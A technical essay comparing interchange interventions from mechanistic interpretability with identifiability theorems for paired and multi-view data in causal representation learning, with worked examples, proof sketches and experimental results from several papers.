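# Counterfactual input pairs in interchange interventions compared with paired and multi-view data

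## Interchange interventions, paired data and identifiability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In an interchange intervention, one of the field's standard experiments, a researcher runs the network on one input, sets some of the activations to the values they take on a second input, and records how the output changes. Researchers in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, try to recover the hidden causes behind raw data such as images. Several of the field's theorems also require pairs, either two observations of one case before and after something changed, or two recordings that share some of their causes.

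Researchers use interchange interventions to support claims such as "this layer stores the sum of the first two numbers". Such a claim picks one hidden variable out of many candidates. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which data are enough to determine that choice, so it matters whether they apply to interchange interventions.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal variable is a quantity that an intervention can set and that affects other quantities. A causal model is a set of such variables with one mechanism for each, a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) uses this deterministic form. Elsewhere in the causal literature, mechanisms usually also take exogenous noise, an input that the model does not explain. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual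 Generation* (Komanduri, Wu et al., 2023) uses the form zᵢ = fᵢ(εᵢ, parents of zᵢ), where εᵢ is the noise. If two patients take the same dose of a drug and recover at different speeds, the model represents the difference as noise. To ask what would have happened to one of them on a higher dose, one keeps that patient's noise, changes the dose and recomputes everything downstream. The result is a counterfactual in the technical sense.

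A neural network is a causal model without noise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where the input X is the only exogenous variable. The input and the intervention therefore fully determine the activations and the output.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention, such as setting a neuron to zero, replaces a mechanism with a constant, so the variable stops responding to its causes. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function. The site is the place in the network where the researcher intervenes. It can be a whole layer, the activations at one word position, or a subspace (certain directions within a layer's activations).

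### Swapping a hidden sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. This hypothesis is a high-level model, a small causal model meant to describe what the network computes. The model has inputs A, B and C, a hidden sum P = A + B, and an output O = P + C.

The experiment runs the network on a base input, (4, 2, 8), and takes the replacement value from a source input, (2, 6, 7). On the base, P = 6 and O = 14. On the source, P = 8 and O = 15. Setting P to its source value while keeping C at its base value of 8 gives O = 8 + 8 = 16, an output that neither input gives by itself.

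The researcher then does the same thing inside the network:

1. Run the network on the source and save the activations at the site that supposedly holds P.
2. Run the network on the base, overwrite the site with the saved activations, and let the later layers compute as usual. This is the patched run.
3. Compare the output with 16.

In symbols, write h(s) for the site's activations on source s, and N(b; h ← h(s)) for the output of network N on base b with the site held at those values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the interchange intervention in essentially this way. The high-level model M has a matching swap, and the researcher's hypothesis is that for every b and s

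N(b; h ← h(s)) = M(b; P ← P(s)).

The alignment map is the function that matches parts of the activations to the high-level variables whose roles they play. Here it pairs the site with P.

Interchange interventions take a value from a second run because nobody knows in advance which activation vector represents "P is 8", and a handmade vector might not represent anything. The source run supplies a vector that the network produces itself. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions whose values arise from some input.

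A single well-chosen pair can distinguish between several hypotheses. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They tested seven hypotheses about what a layer might hold: any one of the inputs, any sum of two, or the full total. For the base and source above, each hypothesis predicts a different output.

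| Quantity the site holds | Value from the source | Remainder from the base | Output of the patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 8 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 4 + 8 | 18 |
| C | 7 | 4 + 2 | 13 |
| A + B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A + C | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B + C | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| A + B + C | 15 | none | 15 |

If the network ignored the site, the output would stay at 14. An output of 16 does not prove that the site holds P, because a site that holds A and B separately, before they are added, would also give 2 + 6 + 8 = 16.

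In GPT-2 small, Pîslar and colleagues could locate each of the three inputs separately up to layer 4. At layer 11, only the sum of all three fitted. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two-number sums. They suggest this is probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. But the sum of the first two was only partly accurate, and they take this to mean that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

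### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy measures partial accuracy as the share of base-source pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the input is three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. In larger problems, researchers can only sample the pairs. Order matters because swapping the base and source can change the prediction. For example, putting the base's P into the source gives a prediction of 6 + 7 = 13.

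The score depends on which input pairs are used. If every input serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*. A site that the network ignores also passes the test whenever A + B is the same in both inputs. With all numbers equally likely, this happens for 670 of the 10,000 combinations of two (A, B) pairs, so the baseline is 6.7% rather than zero. Benchmarks fix the pairs in advance so that all entrants face the same swaps. In the benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), every test input comes with its own counterfactual inputs, which serve as sources.

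The measure does catch failures that ordinary accuracy misses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a tiny network for logical AND, with two hidden units that compute 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂. The network outputs True when the two units add up to more than 1, which is correct on all four possible inputs. The high-level model aligns the first unit with the first input and the second unit with the second. With (False, True) as base and (True, False) as source, swapping the first unit makes the high-level model compute True AND True, which is True. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs False. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, for an accuracy of 81.25%. Although 0.45 and 0.5 each come from an ordinary run, no input produces them together.

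### What unpaired data cannot settle

Causal representation learning assumes that hidden variables z produce the observations x through a mixing function g, so that x = g(z). The analyst starts with only x, which might be pixels, text or activations, and tries to recover z without a high-level model to test.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a probability model identifiable if two different parameter settings never give the same distribution of observations. In one of their counterexamples, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution and reporting heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore both give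 heads about 84% of the time, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

The strict definition of identifiability is too strong for hidden variables, because their order and units do not matter. Usually the data need only determine the variables up to a stated class of harmless changes. Some results identify only blocks, which are groups of variables that the data separate from the others but not from one another.

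The classic failure takes a few lines. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and a rotation preserves area, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent standard normal variables. Let g′ be a second mixing function that rotates u back to z and then applies g. Then g′(u) = g(z) = x for every observation, so z with g and u with g′ generate the same data, even though changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂.

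Suppose A and B in the running example were two such normal variables. Then u₁ is (A + B)/√2, which is P rescaled. The observations fit a world whose basic variables are A and B just as well as one whose basic variables are P and the difference B − A. This application to P is a deduction from the rotation argument, not a published result. Researchers want to know something very similar about a layer, namely whether it holds A and B or their sum.

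Normal distributions are unusually symmetric, and if the mixing is linear, this problem disappears once the hidden variables are independent and not normal. Linear independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on this. The problem returns with nonlinear mixing. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that with no limit on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic construction to Darmois in 1952. Given two observed quantities x₁ and x₂, it replaces x₂ with its rank among all cases that have the same x₁, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction has a uniform distribution whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. This makes x₁ and the fraction a valid pair of independent "hidden" variables, even though x₁ is an observation and may itself be a mixture.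 Starting from a different mixture of x₁ and x₂ gives another such pair. Independence therefore doesn't show that the true sources have been found, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) also stresses.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known form of the result. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave their distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. One such map converts each variable to a standard normal, rotates them together, and converts back, so the argument also covers uniform variables. The old and new variables can produce the same distribution of x, so a method trained only on x cannot tell which set is the right one. If its representation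 separates the variables in one set, it mixes those in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even with infinitely many samples.

The same team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with six methods. Random seeds and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, so it rules out success only when a method assumes nothing about the structure of the data. Real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

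The argument also holds when x is not an image. If we record a layer's activations on a million inputs but don't keep track of which input produced which activations, the same ambiguity applies.

### Pairs as a repair

Now suppose that every observation comes with a partner in which only A has changed. The two members of each pair differ in one number when described by A and B, but in two when described by P and B − A. An analyst who knows that only one variable changed can therefore discard the rotated description. Several theorems on paired data build on this idea. One, summarised in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), shows that hidden causal variables and their structure can be recovered from observations before and after random, unknown interventions, with the same exogenous noise in both members. Others use two views, which are separate observations generated from overlapping sets of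 hidden variables.

A base and a source closely resemble such a pair. They pass through one network with fixed weights and no internal noise, and the patched run even seems to change P and nothing else upstream of the output. But between (4, 2, 8) and (2, 6, 7) all three inputs change, and so do P and O. The researcher also chooses which site to treat as P. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes activation patching (the general practice of copying activations between runs) as evidence about interventions. It notes that counterfactuals also require a statement of what stays fixed, and it lists the question of when interventions and counterfactuals coincide in transformers as an open problem. *Position* (2026) catalogues assumptions behind patching studies, including that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. Pairs solve the identifiability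 problem of unpaired data only when they meet the conditions of a theorem. Does a base-source pair meet them, and if so, is P among the variables it identifies?

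## What pairs taken before and after an intervention identify

A pre- and post-intervention pair shows the same case before and after an intervention, with any noise the intervention doesn't affect unchanged. Three papers published between 2020 and 2022 prove that such pairs can identify hidden variables that single observations do not. In each, the analyst sees only the observations, x = g(z), and does not know which hidden variables changed. The papers that put fewer restrictions on how the hidden variables relate to one another make stronger assumptions about the intervention.

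### Independent variables, some of them redrawn

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) assume that the hidden variables z₁, …, z_d are independent and do not affect one another. The first observation is x₁ = g(z). For the second, k of the d variables take new random values, the rest keep their old ones, and the same g produces x₂. The set S of variables that keep their values varies at random from pair to pair.

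The theorem has four conditions:

- All the variables have the same continuous distribution, before and after the redraw. This costs little, because a suitable rescaling turns any continuous variable into a uniform one.
- The mixing function g is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth too.
- The number k is the same in every pair, and the analyst knows it.
- For every variable i, there is a positive chance that two independently drawn shared sets have i in common and nothing else.

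Any model of this form that reproduces the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ then recovers the true hidden variables, up to their order and a one-to-one relabelling of each variable's values.

Suppose a rival model also fits the data. In its description of any pair, d − k coordinates must stay the same. A coordinate that depended on a redrawn variable would change, so the constant coordinates can depend only on the variables in S. Suppose the hidden variables are A, B and C. A counting argument shows that some coordinate stays the same both when the shared set is {A, B} and when it is {A, C}. This coordinate depends only on A and B, and also only on A and C, so it depends only on A. The fourth condition lets the analyst repeat this for every variable. If C were the only variable that ever changed, the shared set would always be {A, B} and the pairs could not distinguish A from B, because P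 = A + B and the difference B − A would also stay constant in every pair.

The published proof also includes the claim that, for a fixed S, the rival's changing coordinates depend only on the redrawn variables. This does not follow when two or more variables are redrawn. For example, suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent standard normal variables, each pair keeps z₁ and redraws z₂ and z₃, and the rival rotates (z₂, z₃) by an angle that depends on z₁. The rotated coordinates are still independent standard normals and change in every pair, but each of them depends on z₁. This counterexample is a deduction, not a published correction. The theorem still holds, because the fourth condition isolates each variable using only the constant coordinates.

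Locatello and colleagues turned the idea into a training method for variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few random variables and reconstruct it from them. The method compares the codes of the two images, treats the coordinates that differ least as shared, and averages them. Since k is rarely known, the method estimates it with a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. On five image data sets, 6,000 models trained on pairs did better than 9,000 trained on single images, and they did best when few variables changed. The researchers could also pick out good models by their reconstruction error on pairs, without true labels, which they had failed to do for single images in an earlier study. Telling an algorithm which variable had changed helped if that was the only change, and hurt if others had changed as well. The hidden variables in these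 data sets are discrete, so the experiments support the method outside the theorem's conditions.

### Dependent variables moved by fixed amounts

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, drop the strong assumption that the latent variables are independent. They allow z any continuous distribution in which every combination of values can occur, however strongly the variables depend on one another. Instead, they restrict the intervention by assuming that every case receives every shift in a list of unknown shifts δ₁, …, δ_m, so the analyst sees x = g(z) together with x̃ₖ = g(z + δₖ) for each k. Their example is an agent that nudges balls about a scene, with a picture taken just before and just after each nudge. They leave out later consequences, such as a ball falling off the edge of a table.

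The analyst trains an encoder f and at the same time guesses the shifts, so that f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ in every case. Write a(z) = f(g(z)) for the map from true to recovered variables. The training condition becomes

a(z + δₖ) = a(z) + δ′ₖ for every z and every k.

If the true shifts together span all d dimensions, as do the guessed shifts, and the function a satisfies a regularity condition, then a(z) = Az + c for an invertible matrix A, so the encoder has recovered the hidden variables up to a linear mixture and an offset.

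The regularity condition matters because the training condition alone does not make the slope of a constant. Differentiating the training condition shows only that the slope is the same at z and z + δₖ. With a single variable and a shift of 1, for example, the function a(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz) satisfies a(z + 1) = a(z) + 1 exactly and is smooth and invertible, but it isn't a straight line. Ahuja and colleagues exclude it by requiring, in effect, that the curvature of a along the shift be zero at more than a few isolated points, which for the functions they consider means that it is zero everywhere. Nobody can check this directly, because a contains the unknown g. A second shift of √2 on the same variable would also exclude the sine curve, because a continuous slope that repeats at intervals of both 1 and √2 has to be constant. The sine example and the second-shift remedy are deductions from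 the training condition.

Sparsity then removes the linear mixture. Suppose that each true shift moves one variable, that there are as many shifts as variables, and that the analyst's guessed shifts also move one variable each. Because Aδₖ = δ′ₖ, every column of A has a single non-zero entry, so the recovered variables are the true ones up to order, scale and offset. The analyst does not need to know which variable moved or how far. An encoder that returns P and B − A is ruled out, because a shift in the variable A alone moves both of its outputs.

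This result is stronger than that of Locatello and colleagues, who recover each variable only up to an arbitrary one-to-one relabelling of its values. It is stronger because each shift has a fixed size, so it must change the recovered variable by the same amount whatever the starting value. If the shifts move several variables at once, the analyst recovers only blocks of variables, each up to a linear mixture. Where blocks overlap, the analyst recovers the smallest overlap. The theorem does not give a causal graph, because the second picture is taken before the shift has any knock-on effects.

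### Variables that cause one another

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, let the hidden variables influence one another along an unknown causal graph, and let the effects of an intervention spread before the second observation. Their pairs arise in five steps:

1. Draw a noise value εᵢ for each variable, independently of the others.
2. Compute the causal variables z from the noise, causes before effects, and decode x = g(z).
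3. Draw an intervention target at random, either one variable or none.
4. Draw new noise for the target and keep every other noise value.
5. Give the target a new mechanism that ignores its causes, recompute all the variables, and decode x̃ = g(z̃).

A perfect intervention is one that cuts a variable off from its causes, as in the last step. It differs from setting the variable to a constant only in that the new value is random.

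For example, let z₁ cause z₂ through z₂ = z₁ + ε₂, with z₁ = 3 and ε₂ = 1, so that z = (3, 4) before the intervention. Setting z₁ to 5 also changes z₂, which gives z̃ = (5, 6). Setting z₂ to 10 leaves z₁ unchanged, which gives z̃ = (3, 10).

The theorem requires the following:

- The rival models have the same number of variables, and all variables are real numbers.
- The graph has no cycles and is faithful, which means that the effects along its arrows never cancel so as to leave two causally connected variables statistically independent.
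- For any fixed values of its causes, a variable is a smooth, invertible function of its own noise.
- The mixing function g is smooth and invertible on its range, with a smooth inverse.
- All interventions are perfect, and the target family contains every single variable and the empty target, each with positive probability.

Two such models then produce the same distribution of pairs (x, x̃) if and only if they have the same causal graph and the same variables, up to the order of the variables and a smooth one-to-one relabelling of each variable's values.

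The proof starts from two models, the true one and a rival, that produce the same pairs. The map φ translates the true variables into the rival's by decoding with g and then encoding with the inverse of the rival's mixing function.

Pairs with different targets lie on different surfaces. A pair (z, z̃) consists of 2n numbers. If the target is a single variable, the n numbers of the old state and the target's new value determine the whole pair, so the pairs with that target lie on a surface of n + 1 dimensions. In the example, an intervention on z₁ gives pairs with z̃₂ − z̃₁ = z₂ − z₁, and an intervention on z₂ gives pairs with z̃₁ = z₁. These are two three-dimensional surfaces in a four-dimensional space, and a pair lies on both with probability zero. The distribution of all pairs is therefore a mixture of components that do not overlap. Since φ preserves that distribution, it must map each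 component onto one of the rival's components, which matches every true target with one rival target.

**Each rival variable depends on one true variable.** Matching the targets is not enough to show this. Suppose a rival model uses z₁ and the difference z₂ − z₁ as its variables. Setting z₁ to 5 leaves the difference at 1, and setting z₂ to 10 leaves z₁ at 3, so exactly one of the rival's variables changes in each pair. The rival is ruled out because the interventions are perfect, which means the new value of z₂ is drawn without regard to z₁. If that value is 10, the difference becomes 7 when z₁ is 3 and 5 when z₁ is 5. Its distribution therefore depends on the old state, which a perfect intervention in the rival model would not allow.

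In general, when the old state is fixed, φ is a function of the target's new value alone. This function must map the distribution of new values in the true model to the one in the rival model, and neither distribution depends on the old state. On the real line, only two smooth functions map one given distribution to another, one increasing and one decreasing. Because φ is continuous, it can't switch between them as the old state changes. So φ doesn't vary with the old state, and each rival variable is a function of one true variable.

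The two models also have the same causal graph, up to relabelling. After an intervention on zᵢ, another variable responds to the new value exactly when zᵢ is one of its direct or indirect causes. Relabelling variables one at a time neither creates nor removes such a response, so corresponding variables have the same direct and indirect causes in both models. The same argument about distributions on the real line shows that the noise variables also match one to one. The mechanisms must then correspond, and a mechanism that depends on a given variable in one model depends on its counterpart in the other, so the direct causes are also the same.

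### Where the proof stops working

Brehmer and colleagues give counterexamples for two of their conditions. If an intervened variable still responds to its causes, adding z₁ to z₂ in both the ordinary and the intervened mechanism gives a new model that produces exactly the same pairs. They call the assumption of perfect interventions, which rules this out, arguably the worst mismatch between their assumptions and real systems.

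In the other counterexample, z₁ and z₂ are angles, z₁ causes z₂ by addition around a circle, and each intervention picks a new angle uniformly. Subtracting z₁ from a uniform angle gives another uniform angle whatever z₁ is, so the shift that ruled out the rival model in the numerical example is no longer visible. Models with and without an arrow from z₁ to z₂ then produce identical pairs. Identification fails for the same reason when variables have several dimensions, because one can rotate them by an amount that depends on another variable, as in the counterexample to the proof of Locatello and colleagues.

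The condition that every variable is sometimes an intervention target also matters, because in many systems some variables can't be changed. Part of the model may still be identifiable in that case, but Brehmer and colleagues leave open exactly which part.

### Experiments on simulated pairs

To test the theorem, Brehmer and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that encodes each observation as a set of noise values, infers which of them the intervention changed, and learns the functions that turn noise into causal variables. They call it an implicit latent causal model because it does not represent the causal graph explicitly. A separate algorithm recovers the graph afterwards. One baseline has the same design but assumes that the hidden variables are independent, much like the method of Locatello and colleagues. Another is an ordinary autoencoder that ignores the pairing of observations.

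The experiments used three kinds of data. The toy data have two variables, one causing the other, scrambled by a random invertible function. The Causal3DIdent images show an object under a spotlight. Their three causal variables are the object's colour, the spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position, and the dataset has six versions with different causal graphs. CausalCircuit, which the team built for these experiments, shows a robot arm pressing buttons that control three lights, some of which affect others. The disentanglement score is 1 when each learned variable reflects a single true variable.

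| Data | Disentanglement, causal model | Disentanglement, independence baseline | Disentanglement, unpaired baseline | Wrong edges, causal model | Wrong edges, independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal3DIdent (average) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.67 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 | 5 |

The independence baseline recognised the target of an intervention as often as the causal model did (96% of the time on the toy data, 98% on Causal3DIdent and 100% on CausalCircuit), but it still got the variables wrong. This fits the proof, in which matching the targets still allows a description in terms of noise, and only perfect interventions exclude that description.

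All of this data comes from simulators that produce pairs in the form the theorem assumes. In tests with up to twenty variables, the method worked up to about ten and got worse beyond that. When the team gave the lights discrete states instead of continuous brightness, which violates the theorem's assumptions, the model had difficulty separating the variables. An alternative design that represents the graph explicitly found the right one in four of six image data sets. It failed in the other two, with disentanglement scores of 0.45 and 0.43, and its results depended heavily on the random seed. An identifiability theorem guarantees the right answer given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but in these failures training got stuck on wrong graphs. Brehmer and colleagues describe the setting as "currently far from practical".

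### When only some things can be changed

All of these theorems assume that whatever the intervention does not touch stays exactly the same. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Triplet* that such pairs are perfect counterfactuals, which rarely occur in nature. A robot can open a drawer and try to leave the rest of the kitchen alone, but the camera, the shadows and its own arm will still alter the picture, and there are some properties of the scene it cannot change. Liu and colleagues call pairs collected under these limits actionable counterfactuals, and note that they fall outside the identifiability results of both Locatello and colleagues and Brehmer and colleagues.

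The benchmark contains 100,000 pairs of images from simulated homes, covering 7 kinds of action on 24 kinds of object, and 2,632 pairs from videos of people in real kitchens. A model has to name the action from the images before and after it. The test set includes either object-action combinations absent from training or new kinds of object.

On images of single objects, a standard network named 96% of actions correctly for familiar combinations of action and object, and 36% for new ones. It had learned to infer the action from the object, as shown by a classifier that could name the object 87% of the time from the network's internal representation of the action alone. A penalty on storing the object's identity raised the score on new combinations to 41%, and a penalty that pushed most of the representation to stay the same between the two images raised it to 47%. The reported spread between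 runs is 13 to 18 points, so the ranking of the three networks is only suggestive. The second penalty also needs labels for the parts of the representation that each action affects, and the theorems do not require these labels.

Scenes with many objects were harder.

| Setting | Familiar objects | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes, standard network | 83% | 30% |
| Simulated scenes, true outline of the changed object supplied | 90% | 42% |
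| Simulated scenes, object parts learned without labels | 66% | 21% |
| Real kitchens, standard network | 42% | 17% |
| Real kitchens, image regions from a pretrained model | 52% | 27% |

Knowing which object changed clearly helps, but in the simulated scenes the model that had to discover the objects by itself did worse than a standard network with no built-in representation of objects. These results are limited evidence about the theorems because the benchmark tests whether models can name actions, not whether they recover hidden variables. The main experiments also use general-purpose image models and object-discovery models, not the pair-based methods of Locatello and colleagues or Brehmer and colleagues. Liu and colleagues add that the objects in their simulated data have only two states, such as open and closed, which would violate the theorems' continuity conditions.

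### Pairs compared with unpaired interventional data

Most experiments do not produce pairs. A researcher collects one sample of untreated cases and, for each intervention, a sample of different cases that received it. These data determine the distributions of observations before and after an intervention, called the marginals. Pairs also determine the joint distribution, because each observation before the intervention is matched with the one after it.

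The joint distribution can differ when the marginals agree. Let z₁ and ε be independent standard normal variables. In one model z₂ = ε. In another, z₂ = ε when z₁ is positive and −ε otherwise. Because ε is symmetric around zero, z₂ has the same standard normal distribution in both models, whatever the value of z₁ and whatever anyone sets it to. No collection of unpaired samples, with or without interventions, can tell the models apart. One pair in which z₁ goes from −1 to 1 settles the matter, since z₂ stays put in the first model and changes sign in the second. (The second model breaks faithfulness, so the theorem of Brehmer and colleagues doesn't cover it. It serves here only to show what the marginals leave out.)

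The same difference affects Brehmer and colleagues' assumption that each variable is an invertible function of its own noise. They remark that, given some smoothness, one can rewrite any causal model in this form without changing its distributions before or after an intervention. The rewriting may change the distribution of pairs, however, so the assumption is a substantive claim about the system when the data are paired but not when they are unpaired.

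Pairs can come with less information in another respect. Unpaired interventional data usually arrive sorted into environments, one sample per intervention, so the researcher knows which observations share a target even if the target is unknown. Locatello and colleagues and Brehmer and colleagues mix pairs with different targets together without labels. (In the set-up of Ahuja and colleagues, every case receives every shift, so the analyst does know which pairs share a shift.) The first step of the proof by Brehmer and colleagues makes up for the missing labels by using the fact that pairs with different targets lie on different surfaces. A single unpaired observation gives no such clue, since an image of a lit lamp may come from an intervention on the lamp, an intervention on the switch or no intervention.

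Results on unpaired data that assume no special form for the mechanisms or the mixing function typically require two different perfect interventions on every variable. One per variable can suffice under stronger assumptions about the causal model. A short calculation with density ratios explains the requirement of two. I derived it from the definitions, not from the papers discussed above.

Suppose one sample comes from a perfect intervention that draws zᵢ from a density p, and another from a perfect intervention that draws the same variable from a different density q. Every other mechanism is the same in both samples, and so is the mixing function, with whatever stretching of space it brings. When one divides the density of an observation x in the first sample by its density in the second, everything common to both cancels:

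ratio(x) = p(zᵢ) / q(zᵢ).

The ratio depends on x only through zᵢ, and a researcher can estimate it from the two samples without knowing g. If the ratio always increases or always decreases with zᵢ, it equals zᵢ up to a relabelling of values.

In the earlier example, z₂ = z₁ + ε₂, with standard normal z₁ and ε₂. If two interventions draw z₂ from normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and 0, the logarithm of the density ratio is z₂ − ½, so the researcher can recover z₂ from the data. Suppose instead that the second sample consists of untreated cases and the one remaining intervention is the draw with mean 0. In untreated cases z₂ still depends on z₁, so the logarithm of the ratio becomes z₁²/2 − z₁z₂, which mixes the two variables. This shows that the ratio no longer isolates z₂, but it doesn't prove that one intervention per variable is too few.

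With paired data, one perfect intervention per variable is enough because the state before the intervention is observed. The second step of the proof checks that the target's new value is independent of that earlier state. This check is impossible with unpaired data because nobody observed the treated cases before the intervention. Collecting a pair requires observing the same case twice with its noise unchanged. A laboratory that destroys each cell to measure it can therefore run two interventions on every gene but can never collect a pair.

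## What two views with shared content identify

Brehmer and colleagues can identify a variable because interventions sometimes change it on its own. Other theorems use the hidden variables that have the same value in both views, which are called the shared content. For example, an X-ray and a blood test of one patient share some facts about the patient's health, and two photographs of one object under different lights share the object. These theorems address how much of the shared content an analyst can recover from the pairs alone.

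### Aligning the pair without collapse

One way to train an image network without labels is to alter each picture, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours, and train the network to represent the original and the altered copy alike. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses what such training recovers. It splits the hidden variables into content c, which the alteration never changes, and style s, some of which changes at random. The same mixing function produces both pictures, x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃). The variables may depend on one another, and content may cause style, as when the kind of animal influences its colour. The altered picture is then a counterfactual under a soft intervention on style.

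The encoder g turns each picture into n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content variables. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is zero when both members of every pair get the same representation. An encoder that returns 0.5 for every picture also achieves this, a failure called collapse. The entropy H, which measures how widely the outputs spread, prevents collapse. For outputs between 0 and 1, the highest possible entropy is zero, which only a uniform distribution reaches, and a constant output has an entropy of minus infinity. The whole expression therefore reaches its minimum of zero only if the encoder's outputs are both perfectly aligned and uniform. One such encoder extracts the content and makes it uniform with the Darmois construction.

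In practice, researchers often use a contrastive objective called InfoNCE. For a batch of K pairs, the cost of pair i is

−log [ exp(sim(g(xᵢ), g(x̃ᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(g(xᵢ), g(x̃ⱼ))/τ) ],

where sim measures similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all K pairs. The numerator pulls the members of a pair together, and the denominator pushes xᵢ away from members of other pairs. As K grows, the denominator comes to act as an estimate of the entropy, so InfoNCE approximates the objective in the theorem.

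The theorem assumes that f is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, and that the hidden variables have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere. Every style variable must also have a positive chance of changing, though not necessarily alone, and small changes in any direction must be possible. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Write h(c, s) = g(f(c, s)) for the encoder's output as a function of the hidden variables, and suppose that h depends on some style variable. Its slope in that variable is non-zero at some point, and by continuity also near that point.
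2. With positive probability, a pair straddles the point, with the style variable a little above it in one member and a little below it in the other, and everything else almost unchanged.
3. In those pairs h takes two different values, so the alignment term is positive and g is not a minimiser. Hence h depends on c alone.
4. The outputs are uniform, and this forces h to be invertible. With one content variable the reason is simple. Wherever the slope of h is zero, outputs pile up and their density becomes infinite, whereas a uniform density is 1 everywhere. So h always rises or always falls. For larger blocks, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on an earlier result about maps onto a uniform distribution.

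The encoder has then found the content as a block, up to an invertible map. The objective cannot identify the content more precisely than this. If an encoder g gives both members of a pair the same output, so does g followed by any smooth, invertible, volume-preserving map k from the cube of possible outputs to itself. The outputs also stay uniform, so both encoders have the same loss. One such map comes from the rotation used in the impossibility result for unpaired data. If the content consists of two independent standard normal variables A and B, an encoder that returns their percentiles has the same loss as one that returns the percentiles of A + B and B − A. The pairs separate content from style, but the ambiguity of unpaired data remains inside the content block. A block of one variable is the exception, because the only smooth maps that keep a single uniform variable u uniform are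 u and 1 − u.

To test the theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style variables, mixed them with a random neural network, and trained an encoder with InfoNCE. They then tried to predict the true variables from the learned representation and scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect.

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence among the hidden variables | R² for content | R² for style |
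|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | the same, and content causes style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 is not necessarily a failure, because when content causes style, some of the style is predictable from the content. In the simulation that gave 0.37, however, content and style are independent, so some style must have leaked into the representation. If the representation has too few dimensions, the encoder learns a mixture of the content variables. If it has too many, the encoder uses the spare ones for style, which raises the entropy.

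### Pairs that agree on A + B

In the running example, some pairs of inputs agree on A + B and differ in everything else, such as (4, 2, 8) and (3, 3, 5). If a function F of the input takes the same value on both members of every such pair, then F depends only on A + B. This is an elementary deduction, not a published result.

F has the same value on any two inputs with the same sum A + B. If the inputs differ in all of A, B and C, they form a pair, so F is equal on them. If they share some of these values, a chain of pairs connects them. For example, (4, 2, 8) and (4, 2, 5) each form a pair with (3, 3, 1), so F is equal on all three. The inputs (4, 2, 8) and (3, 3, 8) are connected through (3, 3, 1) and then (4, 2, 5).

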